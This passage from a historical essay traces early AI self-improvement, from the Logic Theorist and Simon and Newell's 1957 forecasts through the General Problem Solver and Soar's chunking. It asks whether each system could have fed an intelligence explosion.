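They gave LT the axioms and had it try to prove the first 52 theorems of chapter 2 in Whitehead and Russell's order. Whenever LT proved a theorem, it stored the result for use in later proofs. It proved 38 of the 52, or 73 per cent. About half of the proofs took less than a minute each, most of the others took between one and five minutes, and a few took between 15 and 45 minutes. The time rose sharply, perhaps exponentially, with each extra step, so LT had difficulty with proofs more than a few steps long. When it could not find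 a proof, it eventually stopped. Despite these limits, Simon was soon making bold public claims for the program.

Newell and colleagues then changed what LT had in its memory. They describe five runs on two of the theorems:

| Theorem | In memory, besides the axioms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.12 | All the earlier theorems | Proof in one step, after about 10 seconds |
| 2.12 | Nothing | No proof |
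| 2.12 | Theorem 2.03 | Proof in three steps, after 15 minutes |
| 2.48 | All the earlier theorems | Proof after about 45 minutes |
| 2.48 | Theorem 2.16 | Proof after about 15 minutes |

Theorem 2.12 of *Principia* is "p implies not-not-p". The theorem just before it is "p or not-p", and replacing p with not-p gives "not-p or not-not-p", which means the same as theorem 2.12. Proving theorem 2.12 is therefore almost trivial when the earlier theorem is in memory. Theorem 2.03, "(p implies not-q) implies (q implies not-p)", offers a less direct route. Applying detachment with it reduces the problem to "not-p implies not-p", which still needs its own proof.

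With theorem 2.48, however, the stored theorems slowed LT down. It took three times as long with all of them as with only theorem 2.16, because the others led it into many dead ends.

A rough calculation shows how both results are possible. Suppose LT finds five known theorems worth trying at each step, and the shortest proof has three steps. LT then has 5 × 5 × 5, or 125, sequences to explore. Now suppose LT has learned more theorems and finds ten worth trying at each step. If one of the new theorems provides a proof in a single step, LT has only ten possibilities to check. But if the shortest proof still has three steps, it has 1,000. The extra theorems help only if they shorten the proof enough to make up for the wider search.

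### What kind of improvement was this?

Newell and Shaw wrote in *Programming the Logic Theory Machine* (1957) that LT "modifies some of its processes in the light of experience". In the 1958 paper, Newell and colleagues called LT primarily a "performance machine", meaning that it solved problems rather than learning how to solve them, but they identified three ways in which it did learn.

The Logic Theorist's (LT's) most important form of learning was storing theorems. LT could use a stored theorem to prove others, whereas a stored proof would only have helped it prove the same theorem again. During a proof, LT also kept a list of the subproblems it had tried so that it would not repeat them. One version recorded which theorems had been useful with each method and tried those first the next time. This could shorten the search through a large store of theorems, but the 1958 paper gives no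 figures for how well it worked.

LT therefore counts as self-improving under the broad definition, and it had a form of feedback, since it used the theorems from one round of work in the next. But the stored theorems did not improve its methods or its similarity test. Even the version that kept records of past success only changed the order in which it tried theorems, following a rule its programmers had fixed. Newell and colleagues acknowledged that its "total repertory of methods remains constant".

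People also did much of the work that made LT's learning possible. They chose the problems and followed Whitehead and Russell's order, in which earlier theorems often help to prove later ones. Newell and colleagues found that LT's success depended heavily on this order. It's not quite clear where all the stored theorems came from. The 1958 paper describes them as theorems that LT had proved, but elsewhere says LT had "all the prior theorems" when it tried to prove theorem 2.48. If that means every earlier theorem in the chapter, the experimenters must have supplied any that LT had failed to prove.

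The experiments provide little evidence about returns. Newell and colleagues compared only a few individual cases, which showed that more knowledge could make LT either much faster or much slower. To estimate a gain ratio, they would have had to test LT on the same set of problems after each new batch of stored theorems. The JOHNNIAC's small memory also limited how many theorems LT could keep.

In 1958 Newell and colleagues wrote that LT could not yet learn new methods for attacking problems or change the descriptions in its similarity test to make its searches more efficient. Either kind of learning would have changed how LT looked for proofs instead of just adding to what it knew. They were working on new forms of learning for LT but had no results to report, and they later returned to the idea in plans for the General Problem Solver.

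## Simon and Newell's forecasts, 1957–1965

In November 1957, nine months after the first report on the Logic Theorist's experiments, Herbert Simon addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research applies mathematics to practical planning, such as deciding how much stock a warehouse should hold. The society's journal printed the address early the next year. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) credits the content to both men, although Simon alone presented it.

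Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts from Simon and Newell. They thought that operations research had so far dealt mainly with well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure, and that most executive decisions were not of this kind. A sick-leave policy has to be drafted in words, nobody has a good measure of how well a school system works, and most practical problems have no known algorithm.

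Simon and Newell expected heuristics to let computers handle ill-structured problems, though they admitted that successful examples were "still very few". One program had learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, and the Logic Theorist could find proofs. A manufacturer had a computer that designed small electric motors. Another computer played a fair game of checkers, and the ILLIAC at the University of Illinois composed music, apparently using Palestrina's counterpoint.

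On this evidence, Simon told the audience that the world now had machines "that think, that learn, and that create". Their ability to do these things would increase rapidly until, "in a visible future", they could handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He also said that people would have to consider their role in a world where machines outstrip them in intellectual power and speed. He and Newell made four predictions for the next ten years:

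1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
2. A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

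### What was supposed to drive the growth

The address bases the predictions on the programs that already existed and the speed at which research was progressing. The growth was to come mainly from the people doing that research, who were programmers and psychologists. Hardware plays little part in the argument. Simon said that people could program "any large high-speed computer" to show intuition, insight and learning, which suggests that he thought the computers of 1957 were nearly good enough. The Dartmouth proposal had likewise described programs, rather than machines, as the obstacle.

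Simon said that researchers knew how to program computers to learn to solve problems, at least in a limited area. Taken literally, his forecast also included learning among the abilities that machines would rapidly improve. But he didn't give better learning as the reason their abilities would grow, or suggest that a machine would build or program the next one. His main example, the Logic Theorist, could store theorems but could not acquire new methods.

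The address describes a feedback process that depends on people. Simon and Newell wanted to find out how people solve ill-structured problems, write programs that worked the same way, and then use the programs to understand human thinking better. This might well produce a series of improving programs, but researchers would eventually run out of human heuristics to copy, and nothing in the process would take the programs much further. This limit fits the forecast, which ends when machines can handle the same range of problems as people. Even the remark about machines outstripping people would hold if computers only applied human methods faster.

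So the address contains a bold forecast about machine intelligence but no argument for an intelligence explosion. Turing's radio talk six years earlier was similar in this respect.

### Bellman's letter

Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, where Newell also worked, wrote to the journal in March 1958. In *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, Bellman (1958) jokingly advised anyone who wanted to be a prophet with honour in their own time to follow what he called the Principle of Optimism: "Never make negative predictions." A single success refutes a forecast that something will never happen, while a forecast that it will happen can stay open indefinitely if it has no deadline. But Simon and Newell had set a deadline, so their forecasts could be proved wrong when it passed.

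Bellman also objected to their vocabulary. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that he thought it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully stating what those words mean when applied to machines. In their *Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell grouped the complaints into three charges, that the predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and answered each in turn. On the vocabulary, they said they had used the words to mean "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

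This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that machines, by definition, can't learn. If we would say that a person who stored theorems and used them to prove others was learning, we should say the same of the Logic Theorist. But the reply doesn't meet the request for a careful statement. "Learn" can also mean working out a better way to study, which the Logic Theorist couldn't do, so using the word without qualification made the program sound closer to general intelligence than it was.

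### How the four predictions turned out

None of the predictions had clearly come true by November 1967.

The chess prediction came true in substance in May 1997, thirty years after the deadline, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Simon had "predicted the win, not the route towards it", as Gigerenzer and Goldstein put it. He had hoped to find the heuristics that expert players use and program a computer to apply them. Deep Blue relied mainly on fast hardware, which the address had barely mentioned. It examined around 200 million positions a second, although it still scored them with a formula of the general kind that Shannon had described. Joe Hoane, one of its programmers, denied that it was an artificial intelligence project.

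Google's AlphaZero (2017) came closer to a machine that learns. Its designers gave it the rules of chess, and it became stronger than any person by playing millions of games against itself. Like Samuel's checkers program, though, it learned by a fixed method.

It is harder to say when the prediction about theorems came true, because computers took over the work in stages. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases and had a computer check them. The theorem was important and new, but people had devised the argument. In 1996 a program by William McCune, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, settled the Robbins problem, a question from the 1930s about which equations are enough to define the algebra of logic. The program found the proof itself, in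 about eight days. Specialists had failed to find one, but the result had little effect on the rest of mathematics.

Nobody would say that of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 found with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael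 Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, confirmed the result with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof came 59 years after the deadline, but the prediction has come true by Simon and Newell's own standard. They spoke of the Logic Theorist as discovering proofs, although people had chosen its theorems. One could still quibble over the word "discover", because Bernhard Riemann thought of the statement and Alpöge guided part of the search for a proof.

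The music prediction has no clear date of fulfillment because it depends on what critics accept. By 1957 "a competent judge" had told Simon that the ILLIAC's music was aesthetically interesting, which is weaker praise than the considerable value the prediction required. Forty years later, the composer David Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence wrote a piece in the style of Bach, and an audience at the University of Oregon thought Bach had written it. They also attributed a human composer's piece to the computer. Fooling an audience isn't quite the same as winning over critics, and Cope's program recombined patterns from music that people had written. Still, some program has probably passed any fair test of the prediction by now.

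The fourth prediction came true only in a loose sense. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which should have been among the first to take up the idea, produced few papers on computer simulation in the 1960s. One reason was that debugging and maintenance took up 56 of the 83 hours a week that the center's computer was in use, on average, in 1965–66. Psychologists came to describe the mind as an information processor in the 1970s, once they had their own computers. Many theories since then could pass as "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs", but most psychologists never wrote their theories as programs.

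Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) counted only one of the four forecasts, the chess match, as a success, though that count is now out of date. In an email exchange about the chess prediction (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon called the four "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in an equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons.

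### Any work a man can do

Simon went further in his own writing on management. In a 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", he expected that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically capable of replacing people in every function in an organization. In his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he forecast that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". AGIRecord, an online log of AI forecasts, marks the 1965 forecast as incorrect in its entry *simon-1965*, because no general-purpose machine could do this in 1985.

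Simon called himself a technical radical and an economic conservative, as Gray (1970) noted in a review of the book. He expected computers to be able to do anything a person can do, but he thought the result would be a continuation of the industrial revolution rather than an economic upheaval.

Simon's reason was that a computer may be able to do a job without being the cheapest way to get it done. *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), a two-page RAND paper, drew the same distinction, arguing that as programmers solved the technical problems, the choice between a person and a computer would depend less on feasibility and more on economic consequences. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, traces Simon's 1960 analysis to the economic principle of comparative advantage, applied to thinking.

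Suppose that in an hour a machine can check 100 invoices or answer 10 complaints, and a person can check 5 invoices or answer 5 complaints. The machine is faster at both. But the machine checks 10 fewer invoices for each complaint it answers, while the person checks only 1 fewer. As long as there aren't enough machines to do everything, a company gets more done by leaving the complaints to people. On this reasoning, people would gradually move into the work where their disadvantage was smallest.

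The argument depends on machine time staying scarce. If the company can rent another machine for less than it costs a person to live, it has no reason to employ the person at a living wage. Comparative advantage guarantees that people will have something useful to do, but it doesn't determine how much anyone will pay them for it.

Simon's income projections show how far he was from imagining an explosion. He expected the average family to have $14,000 a year in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, at the prices of the time. In a review quoted in Technology Job Is No Excuse's *Automation Anxiety* (2013), the economist Robert Heilbroner calculated that the same growth rate, about 3 per cent a year, would bring the figure to $224,000 in a century, and asked whether people would ever want to buy that much. Simon (1966) replied that neither he nor Heilbroner would have trouble spending $28,000, and that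 the world's economic problems for the next two generations were ones of scarcity. He called automation a "bogeyman" that used up worry that should be saved for population, poverty and the bomb.

Neither of them asked whether 3 per cent was the right figure. If machines could do any human work by 1985, they could also do research, design computers and write programs, and there would be no obvious reason for growth to continue at its usual pace. The machines Simon forecast would more than satisfy the threshold premise, but he projected incomes as though they would make no difference to the rate of progress.

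### Dreyfus and the charge of unwarranted extrapolation

By then a more persistent critic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, had appeared at RAND. He gave an informal talk there in August 1964 and turned it into a paper the following year, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965). He began the paper with Simon's predictions and compared them with what programs had done. In game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, he found "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties".

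In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon announced that they had written a chess program. They also wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would provide the extra problem-solving power their other predictions required. In its last official game, in October 1960, the program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Its reputation had grown by then. In 1959 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had told a conference that chess machines could match master play into the middle game.

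Dreyfus found a similar gap in mathematics. The psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby had praised Herbert Gelernter's geometry program for a proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The program had proved that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, one of the first theorems in Euclid, and Pappus had published the same proof in about AD 300. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but they were not. Dreyfus also pointed out that a program by the logician Hao Wang had proved all 52 of the Logic Theorist's test theorems in under five minutes, without using heuristics.

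The best explanation of the pattern came from machine translation, on which five US government agencies had spent about $16 million in ten years. Dreyfus quoted the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had watched researchers quickly solve a large number of problems and conclude that a working system was close. But these were "just the simplest ones", and the few that remained were very hard, so the number of solved problems was a misleading measure of progress. This objection about diminishing returns applies to people improving programs, and it would apply equally to a program improving itself, if the easy improvements come first.

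Dreyfus needed a separate argument to show that progress would stop. He held that people think in three ways that no program for a digital computer could reproduce. They are aware of a whole situation at the fringe of consciousness without checking each part, they can tell what is essential in a problem from what is accidental, and they can work with ambiguity without first listing every possible meaning. Dreyfus agreed that people could program the kinds of activity that don't need these abilities. He thought the rest would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only known example was the brain.

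Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a long and angry reply to Dreyfus. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) separated three claims that Dreyfus had treated as one: that computers are limited in principle, that research had stagnated, and that the limit lay only a little beyond what programs had already achieved. The first would be of no use to a researcher without some idea of where the limit is. On the second, Papert complained that Dreyfus relied on old papers and an unfinished chess program, and a newer program had since beaten Dreyfus. Papert also thought that a maturing field can look stagnant to outsiders because its researchers turn from building whole machines to solving specialised problems, as aircraft engineers had done.

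Papert's best point was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about every possible digital computer from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what one with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do. Deep Blue later showed what such a machine could do in chess.

### Errors of timing and errors of principle

Digital computers eventually did what Simon and Newell predicted for chess and theorems, but later than they forecast. The prediction about psychology failed because it depended on how psychologists would choose to express their theories, which faster progress in computing could not have settled. The reasoning behind all four predictions was also flawed. The Logic Theorist showed that heuristics could find short proofs in elementary logic, but it gave no measure of how much harder other problems were, so "moderate extrapolation" was a guess from a single example.

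Dreyfus was right about that and about the state of the programs in 1965, but wrong about what digital computers could do. They now translate well, handle ambiguous sentences and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Most of the programs that do these things are neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights. Nobody wrote out the rules of thumb they use, and Dreyfus had good grounds for doubting that people ever could. But neural networks still run on digital computers. Papert complained in 1968 that whenever one algorithm failed, Dreyfus concluded that the problem had no solution.

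## The General Problem Solver and the plan for it to improve itself

In 1957, when the Logic Theorist still could not learn new methods, Newell, Shaw and Simon began work on its successor, the General Problem Solver (GPS). The Logic Theorist's methods worked only for logic. GPS was meant to keep a general problem-solving method separate from the facts about any one subject, so that the same program could work on both logic and puzzles. In *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, Newell (1963) explained that the name reflected what they hoped the program would do, which was to handle a wide range of tasks.

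The general method was means-ends analysis, which compares the present state with the goal, finds a difference, and chooses an operation that reduces it. If something prevents the operation, removing that obstacle becomes a smaller problem of the same kind. Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but its staff don't know that the parent needs one, so the parent telephones.

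### How GPS works

GPS works with objects and operators. An object describes a situation, such as a logical expression or the positions of the people in a river-crossing puzzle. An operator turns one object into another. A difference is a way in which two objects do not match. A table that Newell called the table of connections lists the operators that might reduce each difference.

At any moment GPS is working on a single goal, which belongs to one of three types:

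- **Transform** object A into object B. GPS compares the two. If it finds no difference, it has finished. Otherwise it picks a difference and sets up a goal to reduce it, then tries to transform the result into B.
- **Reduce** a difference between two objects. GPS looks up the difference in the table, picks an operator, and sets up a goal to apply it.
- **Apply** an operator to an object. If the object has the form that the operator requires, GPS produces the new object. If not, the mismatch is itself a difference, and GPS sets up a goal to reduce that.

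Pursuing one goal can therefore set up another, and GPS can go through several levels of subgoals before it returns to the original problem. If it gets stuck on a goal, it goes back up a level and tries another route.

Newell's guide follows GPS through a short problem in logic, which is to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". A simplified version of the solution runs:

1. GPS compares the expressions and finds R on the left in one and on the right in the other. This is a difference of position. The table suggests the rule that "A and B" can become "B and A", and GPS applies it to get "(not-P implies Q) and R".
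2. R is now in the right place, but the part in brackets has "implies" where the goal has "or". This is a difference of connective. The table suggests the rule that "not-A implies B" can become "A or B", which gives "(P or Q) and R".
3. P and Q are the wrong way round, so there is another difference of position, this time inside the brackets. The rule that "A or B" can become "B or A" gives "(Q or P) and R".
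4. GPS compares this with the goal and finds no difference.

GPS could apply every operator in this example on the first try. Suppose instead that it has "P implies Q" and needs an expression with "or". The rule in step 2 requires a "not" before the first letter, but P has none. GPS can treat the missing "not" as a difference to reduce, and replace P with not-not-P, which means the same thing. The rule then fits "not-not-P implies Q" and yields "not-P or Q". A program that tried only the operators it could apply immediately would have missed this solution.

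Breaking a problem into subgoals can greatly reduce the search. If a solution takes 20 steps and there are ten choices at each, a blind search has 10²⁰ sequences to consider. If four evenly spaced stages of the solution are known, the program has only five searches of four steps each, or 5 × 10,000 = 50,000 sequences. But the stages have to be the right ones, and in GPS that depends on the differences.

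### What people had to supply

The general part of GPS, which Newell called the core, contained nothing specific to logic. It could compare objects and apply operators only through routines that someone had written for each subject. Newell called the package of material for a subject a task environment, and described it as the particulars that make up, for example, "knowing about chess". For logic, the package included the rules, a routine that compared two expressions and reported the differences, tests of whether expressions were similar or identical, and the table of connections. Newell's instructions for adding a new subject list about twenty items, including the order in which GPS should take up the differences.

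In GPS-2-2, the version Newell described, the core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory and the logic package about 2,100, so nearly a third of the program that solved logic problems was specific to logic. These figures understate what people contributed, because the choice of differences matters far more than the memory they occupy. In the worked example, "position" and "connective" are exactly the features that the available rules change. Someone who understood logic had already noticed this, and GPS used that knowledge to find the three steps.

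GPS-2-2's other finished package was for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river in a boat that holds two people, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The package took about 900 words. The rule format that worked for logic didn't suit boat trips, so the programmers wrote a special routine to carry out the trips. They also added a test for whether a position was allowed.

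In this puzzle, an obvious difference to reduce is the number of people still on the near bank, but it can mislead. In the standard solution, four people are across after five trips, but the sixth trip has to bring two of them back. A program that required the number on the near bank to be lower each time the boat returned there would reject the only move that leads to a solution.

GPS was more general than the Logic Theorist, but people had to work out how to represent each kind of problem and what the differences should be. By 1969 George Ernst and Newell had adapted a later version to eleven kinds of task, including symbolic integration, the Tower of Hanoi and parsing simple sentences. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, an introduction for students of learning theory, points out that GPS also needed well-defined problems. In their 1957 forecasts, Simon and Newell had hoped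 that heuristics would let computers handle the ill-structured problems of executives, where much of the difficulty is deciding what the problem is.

### Finding differences as a problem for GPS

Since so much depended on the differences, the obvious way to improve GPS was to find better ones. In *A Variety of Intelligent Learning in a General Problem Solver* (July 1959), Newell, Shaw and Simon proposed that GPS do this itself. Finding a good set of differences for a subject is also a problem, so it should be possible to state it in a form that GPS can work on. People had talked before about applying a problem solver to its own methods, but this was perhaps the first specific proposal for doing so.

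In GPS's terms, the objects of the new problem are sets of differences instead of logical expressions. Each difference is a small program that checks whether two expressions differ in a particular respect. The operators change a set, for example by adding a difference, dropping one, or splitting one into two narrower ones. The goal is a set that will guide GPS well when it is used on logic problems again.

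The hard part is to say what "well" means. The three rules from the worked example show some of the possibilities:

| Candidate difference | Swap the sides of "and" | Swap the sides of "or" | Turn "implies" into "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expressions are not identical | relevant | relevant | relevant |
| The parts are in a different position | relevant | relevant | |
| The connectives differ | | | relevant |
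| One expression has a letter that the other lacks | | | |

"Not identical" is always true until GPS has solved the problem, but it gives no guidance because it selects every rule. A missing letter is a real obstacle, but none of these three rules can fix it. "Position" and "connective" are useful because each selects only some of the rules. A program could fill in most of this table without help by comparing the two sides of each rule to see what it changes, but coming up with a difference like "position" is much harder.

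It matters a great deal whether a program can judge a set of differences by inspecting such a table, because otherwise it has to try each set on a batch of logic problems. In the earlier example, good intermediate stages cut the search from 10 to the power 20 sequences to 50,000. Even if GPS first had to discard a million bad sets, and tried 50,000 sequences with each, the total would still be about two billion times smaller than the original search. But GPS could keep searching with a bad set past 50,000 sequences without making progress, and it has no sure way to tell a bad set from a good set applied to a difficult problem. Someone has to decide when to give up, and a limit that is too strict will also throw out good sets.

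To search for a better set of differences by means-ends analysis, GPS would also need differences between sets of differences, and another table connecting them to ways of changing a set. For example, the table might link "this set contains a difference that recommends every operator" to splitting that difference in two. Programmers would have to supply all of this before GPS could begin. The plan therefore still relied on human insight, but at a higher level, where it might be more useful because one package for finding differences could serve logic, puzzles and any other subject with suitable operators.

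### Could the process repeat?

If GPS had found better differences for logic in this way, it would have proved theorems with less search. But it would have been no better at finding differences, because differences such as "position" and "connective" don't help judge sets of differences. This would be self-improvement under the broad definition used here, but it wouldn't be recursive.

The scheme still leaves room for a loop, because a package that finds good differences for any subject could in principle be applied to finding differences. GPS would use its existing differences between sets to look for better ones, then use those in the next search. Von Neumann's constructor could be applied to itself in much the same way. With GPS, each round could make the next more productive, as the feedback premise requires.

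Whether it would do so depends on how much each new set of differences improves the search, and the plan for finding differences doesn't settle that. The first good set might remove most of the wasted search and leave little for a second to remove. A small subject like elementary logic may have fewer than a dozen sensible features, and once a program has found them, it gains nothing by looking further. A general method for finding differences would have more scope. But GPS would then need a whole series of smaller evaluations to judge each candidate method, because it would have to use the method to find differences in other subjects and test how well those differences helped to solve problems.

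The computers of the time had little memory for this. GPS had already outgrown the JOHNNIAC, and its programmers rewrote it for larger IBM machines with about 32,000 words of fast memory. In GPS-2-2, roughly 16,000 of these were left as working space, and each goal took 100 to 150 words, according to Newell. Between 107 and 160 goals would therefore have filled the working space, even with nothing else in it. A search through sets of differences, with a search through logic proofs inside it, could easily have needed more goals than that.

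GPS-2-2 never reached the point where it could be tested on improving itself. In February 1963, more than three years after the proposal, its only finished task environments were logic and the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Meanwhile, Simon had started a related program, the Heuristic Compiler, which applied GPS's methods to programming.

That same year the idea appeared in *Computers and Thought*, an anthology that introduced many readers to artificial intelligence. Its editors, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, had both studied under Simon. They hoped that progress on the learning of heuristics, in which a program discovers new rules for guiding its own search, would let researchers "bootstrap" their way to much stronger programs. This is more ambitious than a plan to find differences for logic, and it comes close to the feedback premise, since programs that learned heuristics would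 help to produce better programs. But researchers were to do the bootstrapping. Feigenbaum and Feldman described a promising direction for research and did not predict that the process would run by itself or get faster.

### Programs that found differences

Researchers eventually wrote programs to find differences, once they had a more exact idea of what made a set of differences good. Ernst worked out conditions under which GPS would succeed in a 1969 paper, *Sufficient conditions for the success of GPS*. The central idea is that the differences should be ranked from hardest to easiest, so that removing an easy one never brings back a harder one.

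The clearest example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Each disc on the wrong peg counts as a difference, and the larger the disc, the harder the difference is ranked. With three discs, GPS first tries to move the largest. It can't, because the other two are in the way, so it sets up goals to move them to the spare peg. It can then put the largest disc in its final place. It never has to move that disc again, because smaller discs can always go on top of it, so only a two-disc problem remains.

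If we reverse the ranking, GPS puts the smallest disc on the target peg and then has to move it off again to get another disc underneath it. The objects and operators are the same, but GPS keeps undoing its own progress. In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, counting the people on the near bank causes the same problem.

Ernst's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so GPS may solve a problem that doesn't meet them. They are useful for automatic discovery because a program can check them against the operators without first solving a batch of problems. This avoids the worst difficulty with the 1959 plan, which was the work of testing each set. In 1969 D. S. Eavarone wrote a program that generated orderings of differences for GPS on this basis. Ernst and Michael Goldstein went further in *Mechanical discovery of classes of problem-solving strategies* (1982), describing a program that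 could find strategies of the kind GPS used.

These programs took over some of the work that people had done for GPS, so they are evidence for the weak form of the threshold premise. But they were separate programs, with criteria and search methods that their authors had fixed. GPS could benefit from the differences they found, but the programs themselves stayed the same. Their success depended on puzzles with precise rules, where one can work out what each operator changes. Such a program has nothing to analyse in a subject where people can't list the operators.

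Ernst and Goldstein's program came 23 years after the proposal, and people took most of the important steps in between. The key advance was Ernst's account of why some differences work, which made the search for them manageable. No program had found that account, and a program that only searched through sets of differences could not have expressed it.

### Soar and the storing of results

Newell instead turned increasingly to finding and overcoming the limitations of GPS and the team's other early programs, according to the National Academy of Sciences, and spent much of his last decade on a system called Soar. In *The Research of Allen Newell*, Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) trace the path from GPS to Soar through his work on production systems, which are programs made up of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) described the ultimate goal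 of such work as the foundation for a generally intelligent system that would, among other things, "learn about all aspects of the task and its performance on them".

GPS used a table to select operators. Soar looks for a rule that applies to the current situation. If it can't select a next step, it has reached what its designers call an impasse. It then sets up a subgoal to resolve the impasse and works on that as it would on any other problem.

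In one kind of puzzle, numbered tiles slide around a square frame with one empty space. Soar may have three legal moves and no rule for choosing between them. It sets up a subgoal, tries each move on an internal copy of the puzzle, and chooses one that puts a tile where it belongs. Soar then checks which features of the situation this result depended on, and stores a new rule that recommends sliding a tile into the empty space if the tile is next to that space and belongs there.

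Laird and his colleagues called this process chunking, and each new rule a chunk. When a similar situation comes up, the chunk fires at once and Soar doesn't need the subgoal. The chunk can also apply to a different tile in a different part of the frame, because it leaves out details that didn't affect the result. A modest forerunner in GPS-2-2 transferred the result of one goal to an equivalent one, but Soar kept its chunks for later problems.

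Chunking provided much of the advice that the table of connections had provided in GPS about which operator to use and when. Soar could generate this advice from its own experience on any task where it had subgoals. Since Soar also used subgoals to decide how to approach a problem, it could learn rules for controlling its search as well as facts about the puzzle. Learning also produced feedback, because a chunk from an easy problem could enable Soar to solve a harder one, which would yield further chunks.

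The chunking procedure that built Soar's rules never changed. A person still had to describe each task to Soar, including the legal moves and what counted as success. Soar could get better at using operators more easily than it could come up with a new way of describing a problem, which is often what a new difference is.

### Why more rules could make Soar slower

On every cycle, Soar checks which of its rules match the present situation. A new chunk adds to this work even when it does not apply. Suppose that a chunk saves 50 steps whenever it applies, but makes every step take 0.1 per cent longer. It breaks even if it applies once in 50,000 steps. If it applies less often than that, it slows Soar down overall.

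A system that learns from experience will probably encounter common situations before rare ones, so its first chunks apply most often. Later chunks take about as much work to match but save less on average, so the gain from each new batch shrinks and may become negative. The Logic Theorist had a simple version of this problem when its stored theorems led it into dead ends. DAEDALUS, a later planning program that combined means-ends analysis with learning, searched less as it learned, but it took longer to retrieve what it had learned and solved fewer problems.

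A single chunk could sometimes slow Soar down severely. Suppose Soar finds a route between two towns by way of three others, and stores a rule whose conditions are a road from the present town to a second, a road from there to a third, and so on to the destination. If ten roads leave every town, there are ten ways to match the first condition, 100 ways to match the first two, 1,000 to match three and 10,000 to match four. Nearly all of these lead to the wrong place, but Soar has to consider them before it can tell whether the whole rule applies. The chunk has replaced a search through possible routes with a search through possible matches, which Soar may repeat as the situation changes. Heuristics could pick out promising roads in the original subgoal, but they can't guide the matching process.

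Milind Tambe, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom called these "expensive chunks" in a 1990 paper, and proposed restricting what a rule could express. If each object can have only one value for each attribute, so that a town has one "next road" instead of ten, a condition can match in only one way and the number of possibilities stops multiplying. But each rule then covers fewer situations, so Soar may need many more rules to do the same work.

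Rules that are each quick to match can still slow a program down if there are many of them. In the 1990s Robert Doorenbos, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, redesigned the matching process so that Soar could skip most of the rules that could not apply. Several Soar programs could then learn more than 100,000 rules with little loss of speed. Both remedies changed the machinery underneath Soar's rules, which chunking could not alter, so the researchers had to make the changes themselves.

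## Early programs that wrote programs, 1958–1963

Long before Soar, people had tried to build a machine that wrote programs, which might have made the changes that Soar's researchers had to make themselves. In the 1950s "automatic programming" usually meant a compiler, which translates notation convenient for people into instructions for a machine. IBM released a famous one, Fortran, for its 704 computer in 1957, but its users still had to work out every step. This section uses the term in a stronger sense, for programs that write programs and work out some of the steps themselves. This was the most direct route to the threshold Good had described in 1951, a machine that could do its own programming.

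### Friedberg's learning machine

In the summer of 1957 Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, tried to get an IBM 704 computer at the company's research centre in Poughkeepsie, New York, to find programs by trial and error. *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, a January 1958 news report in the Harvard Crimson, reports that he tried this because he thought machines could translate languages or run organisations only if people either reduced these activities to an exact science or built a machine that could do things without being told precisely how.

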